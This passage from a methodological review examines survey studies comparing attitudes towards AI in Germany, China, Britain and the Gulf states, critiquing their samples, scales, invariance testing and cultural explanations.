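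The evidence on acceptance is mixed. Trust was higher in Britain than in Germany in one of the two surveys above and slightly lower in the other. In the YouGov poll, 25 per cent of people in Britain had a favourable view of AI and 38 to 39 per cent an unfavourable one, while opinion in Germany and the other Western European countries leaned slightly positive.

Attitudes have also changed since Montag's group collected its first data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the Ipsos surveys to track the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. Between 2022 and 2025, that share rose by 12 percentage points in Germany, 9 in China and 5 in Britain. Ipsos then recorded a 12-point fall in Germany in a single year, from 49 to 37 per cent. The share of Germans who felt nervous also fell, from 46 to 41 per cent. This simultaneous drop in perceived benefits and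 nervousness is easier to describe with two scores than with one.

### Does China's AI strategy explain the difference?

Sindermann and colleagues suggest that government policy may have raised acceptance in China. The country's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan aims to make it a leader in AI research. They argue that such a public strategy, backed by large investments, could lead citizens to expect economic and social benefits.

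This is plausible, and it could explain why acceptance differs so much more than fear, since a campaign about the benefits of AI might not change people's worries. But neither study measured participants' exposure to the policy, and because they compared only two countries, any other difference between China and Germany would fit the results equally well.

A plan specific to China also cannot be the whole explanation, because trust in AI is high in other countries too. In the survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, a larger share of people were willing to trust AI in Nigeria (79 per cent) and India (76 per cent) than in China. Trust was generally higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

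Everyday experience with AI is another possible explanation. Ipsos found that 85 per cent of people in China, but only 33 per cent in Germany, said AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years. Edelman reports that people who use AI more often tend to trust it more. The effect could run in either direction, since people who already trust AI are more likely to use it. Government policy could also be part of this explanation, by helping to bring AI into daily life.

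Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, looked at political systems instead of particular policies. They combined the averages from the 47-country survey with a 0-to-10 democracy index and found that people in less democratic countries accepted and trusted AI more. A country five points lower on the index had an acceptance score about 0.67 points higher.

Much of this association overlaps with other differences between countries. After Kiss and Rosa-García controlled for age, gender, education, national income and AI literacy, it shrank from 0.67 points to about 0.23. It remained statistically significant for acceptance but not for trust. AI literacy here means people's knowledge of AI, confidence in using it and whether they have had any training. A government that promotes AI might well increase all three, so controlling for AI literacy could also remove part of the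 effect of policy.

The pattern persisted when Kiss and Rosa-García left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. They suggest that people used to opaque decisions by the authorities may mind them less from machines, or that people tend to defend the institutions they live under and extend that tolerance to AI.

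Kiss and Rosa-García caution that their results are correlations between countries and do not establish a cause. The analysis has only 47 data points, and a relationship between national averages need not hold for individuals. For instance, the people in China who defer most to authority may be no more accepting of AI than other people there.

A reluctance to criticise technology that the government promotes could affect both the national surveys and the ATAI studies. To test for this, researchers would need a method that hides individual answers, such as a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Asking participants about their exposure to official messages would not be enough, because those who had seen the most might also be the most cautious in their answers.

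## British and Gulf Arab participants, and the place of culture in Montag's later work

In late 2023, Montag and Raian Ali's group at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar surveyed people in the United Kingdom and the Arab Gulf states. Most participants were working adults, which removes one of the main weaknesses of the first comparisons with China.

### Well-being and attitudes

Liebherr, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Users' Well-Being and the Role of Personal Factors*, asked 281 people in the UK and 281 in the Gulf how AI contributes to their well-being. They used a general questionnaire on positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, changing only its introduction so that participants answered with AI in mind. This measure differs from the ATAI because somebody could trust AI and still feel that it adds nothing to their life.

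Naiseh, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards AI: The Interplay of Self-Efficacy, Well-Being, and Competency*, measured attitudes with two statements, "I have a positive attitude toward artificial intelligence" and its negative counterpart. The ratings in the table use different scales, so only the last column can be compared across rows.

| | UK | Gulf | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
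| AI's contribution to well-being | 5.95 | 7.42 | 0.84 |
| Positive attitude | 3.17 | 3.88 | 0.74 |
| Negative attitude | 2.80 | 2.24 | −0.50 |
| Self-rated competence with AI | 4.08 | 4.35 | 0.26 |

The Gulf participants were more positive and less negative about AI than the British participants, so a tendency to agree with everything cannot explain the results. But the negative rating adds little to the positive one. The two correlated at −0.87 in the UK and −0.74 in the Gulf, so many people treated the negative statement as the positive one reversed. A negative attitude is also not the same as fear, since people can dislike AI without being afraid of it.

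In *Attitude Towards AI*, Babiker, Alshakhsi and colleagues (2025) treat acceptance and fear separately. In both the British and Gulf Arab samples, people accepted AI more if they felt in control of their own lives, thought it important that AI systems explain their decisions, and believed such explanations were available. Fear was higher among people who believed in conspiracy theories and among those who felt that outside forces control their lives. British women feared AI more and accepted it less than British men did, but the Gulf sample showed no such gap. Liebherr and colleagues cite their own comparison of the two regions, unpublished at the time, in which Arabs accepted AI more and feared it less than the British did.

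No test of scalar invariance supports the averages in the table. A single statement cannot be tested this way, because the test compares responses to several statements.

### Are the Gulf participants more positive about everything?

Naiseh and colleagues also asked how confident people were that they could deal with everyday challenges. The Gulf participants were more confident than the British, although the article states the opposite. It gives averages of 4.35 for the UK and 4.00 for the Gulf, which cannot be right because British men averaged 3.67 and British women 3.45. Combining the averages for men and women gives about 3.55 for the UK and 4.35 for the Gulf, which fits the reported standardised difference of 0.90.

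This could account for part of the other gaps. Within each region, a person one standard deviation more confident than average scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on positive attitude and about 0.47 higher on AI's contribution to well-being. A confidence gap of 0.90 would then go with gaps of

positive attitude: 0.90 × 0.2 ≈ 0.18

well-being: 0.90 × 0.47 ≈ 0.42

That is about a quarter of the observed gap in attitude and half of the gap in well-being. This rough calculation assumes that the link between individuals also holds between regions. Still, it suggests that the well-being score partly reflects how people feel in general, which would not be surprising given where its questions come from. General feeling may also partly explain the finding by Liebherr and colleagues that more neurotic people in both regions saw less benefit to their well-being. A habit of choosing high numbers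 for pleasant statements would produce the same pattern.

Naiseh and colleagues argue that confident people have more positive attitudes partly because they are more competent with AI. In their analysis, competence accounts for a little under half of the link between confidence and positive attitude in the UK and a little over a third in the Gulf. But they measured everything at the same time, so it is just as possible that people who like AI use it more and become competent as a result.

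### A chatbot with and without a human alternative

In *Designing AI to foster acceptance*, Alshakhsi, Almourad and colleagues (2025) asked 316 British and 323 Gulf participants to imagine contacting their internet provider, which uses an AI agent for customer service. Everyone read four versions of the scenario in random order. In two, they could choose a human instead, perhaps after a wait. In the other two, they had to start with the AI. The versions also varied in whether the participant knew of other people who had used the agent, a factor psychologists call social proof.

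After each version, participants answered five questions about benefits, including trust and willingness to recommend the agent, and two about risks and ethical concerns. Benefit scores could range from 0.6 to 8.4 and concern scores from 0.5 to 8.

| Version | Benefits, UK | Benefits, Gulf | Concerns, UK | Concerns, Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only, no known users | 3.12 | 5.50 | 5.08 | 4.51 |
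| AI only, known users | 4.22 | 6.06 | 4.30 | 4.39 |
| Human alternative, no known users | 4.58 | 6.45 | 4.14 | 3.99 |
| Human alternative, known users | 5.24 | 6.81 | 3.78 | 3.86 |

Both features helped in both regions, and the human alternative helped more. Some of the effect may come from the study's design, because the researchers explained the two features beforehand and participants could easily see what varied.

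Alshakhsi and colleagues describe the cultural differences as minor. That fits the general pattern but not the benefit ratings, which were 1.6 to 2.4 points higher among Gulf participants than British ones. The standardised differences, calculated from the published figures, are about 0.95 to 1.2. Concerns differed clearly only in the first version. As with Germany and China, the groups differed much more in their favourable views than in their unfavourable ones.

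The researchers analysed the factor structure of each sample separately and found the same two groups of questions, but they did not test invariance between the regions. The question about positive change for people and society had loadings of about 0.8 on the benefit factor in the UK and only 0.5 to 0.6 in the Gulf, so it may not work in quite the same way in both regions.

### How many separate samples there are

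Liebherr et al. and Naiseh et al. evidently used the same participants, since the numbers of men and women, average ages, employment figures and well-being scores are identical. Babiker et al. also had 281 people from each region, very probably the same ones. The three articles are therefore best read as one comparison with several outcomes, and agreement among them does not count as replication.

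The chatbot sample is at least partly separate from the sample in the other articles. Its British group is larger but includes fewer men (96 versus 126), so neither group can be a subset of the other. Rahman, AlShakhsi and colleagues studied the same two chatbot features in British and Arab participants in *On the role of personality in attitudes toward AI*, apparently with the same data.

That leaves two samples at most, both from the same survey company, TGM Research, and the same few weeks.

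### What the survey company improved

In the first of these samples, students made up only 6 per cent of the British group and 8 per cent of the Gulf group, compared with about 90 per cent of the original German and Chinese samples. More than half of each group worked full time. The company recruited both groups in the same period under the same conditions, and the researchers removed people who failed attention checks or answered too fast.

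The two groups were equal in size, so their averages are about equally precise, but their members differed. About 82 per cent of the Gulf participants had a university degree or were studying for one, compared with 54 per cent of the British. The comparisons in the table of attitudes do not adjust for this. In the chatbot study, the British were also almost eight years older on average, and 70 per cent of them were women, compared with 54 per cent in the Gulf. The age difference probably matters little, since age had almost no relationship with attitudes in the other sample.

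Naiseh and colleagues acknowledge that only people who had signed up with the company, often for the money, could take part. Participants also had to be familiar with AI already. This requirement makes the answers better informed but excludes people who know little about AI. If such people are more common in one region, the requirement affects that region's sample more.

The Gulf group combines people from the member states of the Gulf Cooperation Council, which include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The researchers justify this by citing shared values, social norms and rapid digital development. They report no averages for individual states, so readers cannot tell whether people in these countries think alike about AI.

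### The ATAI statements in Arabic

Translation is a further difficulty. Naiseh and colleagues note that Arabic has more than one term for "artificial intelligence", and that each may have its own associations.

Barajeeh, Yankouskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Validating the Arabic Version*, adapted the ATAI statements to large language models and tested them on 249 Arabic-speaking users. Montag was not involved, but Ali was. After a translation and back-translation, the team tried out the wording on 37 people. Participants also rated the original statements about AI:

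| Statement about AI | Average agreement, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|
| I trust it | 5.83 |
| It will benefit humankind | 7.00 |
| I fear it | 3.91 |
| It will destroy humankind | 3.77 |
| It will cause many job losses | 7.19 |

The average fear score is about 5.0, higher than in any of the German or Chinese samples. But most of the difference comes from the job-loss statement, and without it the average would be 3.8. The Chinese language-model users surveyed by AlShakhsi and colleagues gave the same statement 4.45.

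The adapted versions kept the original's two factors, and the job-loss statement was again the weak point, with loadings of only 0.46 for language models in general and 0.38 for the model each person used most. People who expected benefits for humankind also tended to expect job losses, to a degree the two factors could not explain. These expectations are compatible, but the scale counts the first as acceptance and the second as fear.

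The scales passed the scalar test for men and women. Barajeeh and colleagues did not compare countries, so it remains unknown whether an Arabic score means the same as a British or Chinese one. Half of the participants had a postgraduate degree or were working towards one.

### The IMPACT framework

Montag and his colleagues place most of this work within a framework called IMPACT. Montag, Nakov and Ali (2024), in *Considering the IMPACT framework*, proposed it to organise what might influence people's well-being when they use AI. They later applied it to attitudes as well. The name stands for the interplay of five groups of variables:

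| Variable | Examples |
|---|---|
| Modality | How interactive or autonomous the AI is |
| Person | Age, gender, personality, confidence with technology |
| Area | The product or field, such as health or the military |
| Country/Culture | Cultural setting and regulation |
| Transparency | Whether people can understand how the AI works |

The chatbot study, for example, varied modality and compared countries, while the questions about confidence and competence concern the person. The framework is a useful reminder that attitudes towards AI depend on the type of AI, the person and the place.

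IMPACT is less useful for explaining a difference between countries, because it does not specify how much each variable matters or in which direction it works. Naiseh and colleagues call their study a test of parts of the framework, but it is hard to see what result would have counted against it. The framework also puts culture and regulation under one letter, as Montag does in the University of Macau's magazine, although these are rival explanations of why people in China or the Gulf accept AI more.

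*Shaping attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Montag, Xu and Ali, 2026) combines IMPACT with the Five-Factor-Model of how people form attitudes towards AI, and discusses where the two frameworks agree and differ. (This model is not the Big Five model of personality, which is also called the five-factor model.) According to the University of Macau (2026), the two frameworks arose independently. Agreement between separate groups is some evidence that researchers are looking at the right variables, but it cannot show how much each variable contributes.

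### Culture inferred from nationality

Participants in the studies of well-being, attitudes and the chatbot qualified by where they were born and lived and whether they identified as British or Arab "in terms of norms and culture". The studies did not measure their cultural values. To interpret the results, the researchers rely on scores that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede and his successors published for whole countries. By these scores, Saudi Arabia is more collectivist than the UK, meaning that people put more weight on the group, and higher in uncertainty avoidance, or discomfort with the unknown.

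These two scores can support opposite predictions, so one of them could have explained the result whichever group rated AI more favourably. Alshakhsi and colleagues cite research that found people in countries with high uncertainty avoidance more cautious about automation, which would suggest lower acceptance in the Gulf. Liebherr and colleagues explain the more favourable Gulf ratings by collectivism, arguing that people there may value what AI does for the community.

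The chatbot study allows a better test, because collectivism should make people more responsive to what others do. When there was no human alternative, knowing of other users raised the benefit score by 1.09 points in the UK but only 0.56 in the Gulf. It lowered concerns by 0.78 points in the UK and by a non-significant 0.12 in the Gulf. Benefit ratings in the Gulf were already high and had less room to rise. Concerns there also started lower than in the UK, but they could still fall, since offering a human alternative instead lowered them by 0.52 points. Alshakhsi and colleagues present social proof as especially important in collectivist Gulf societies, but these effects were larger in the UK.

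A similar problem affects an idea in the Chinese language-model study. AlShakhsi and colleagues suggest that attitudes in collectivist societies such as China and the Arab world may depend less on individual confidence, because confidence did not predict acceptance of language models once they controlled for general attitudes towards AI. But confidence was related to those general attitudes. It correlated with ATAI acceptance at 0.38 in China, and in the sample of Naiseh and colleagues it correlated with positive attitude at 0.21 in the UK and 0.22 in the Gulf. The Chinese figure is hard to compare with the other two because the questions differed, but there is no apparent sign of a weaker link in collectivist societies.

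Other explanations are at least as plausible. Alshakhsi and colleagues mention that Gulf media often present AI as a source of progress and that governments there invest heavily in it. Naiseh and colleagues concede that media coverage and government policy, rather than ethnicity or nationality, may explain the differences they found.

Researchers could test the role of culture by asking each participant about their values, as well as their education, income and use of AI. If collectivism explains the gap between British and Gulf participants, the gap should shrink considerably among those with similar values. The questions about values would also have to pass an invariance test.

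Policy and national wealth are harder to separate from culture, because two countries can differ in all three at once. Comparing countries of similar wealth can help. *Revisiting associations between personality and attitudes towards AI* (Montag, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) returns to the subject of the 2022 personality study with data from Germany and Singapore. Both countries are rich, so wealth would be less likely to explain a gap between them than a gap between Germany and China.

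Poorer Arab countries would be a good comparison for the Gulf, since they share its language and much of its culture but not its wealth or its AI programmes. Arabs living in Britain would be just as informative because they live under British policy and see British media, but the surveys' entry conditions excluded them.
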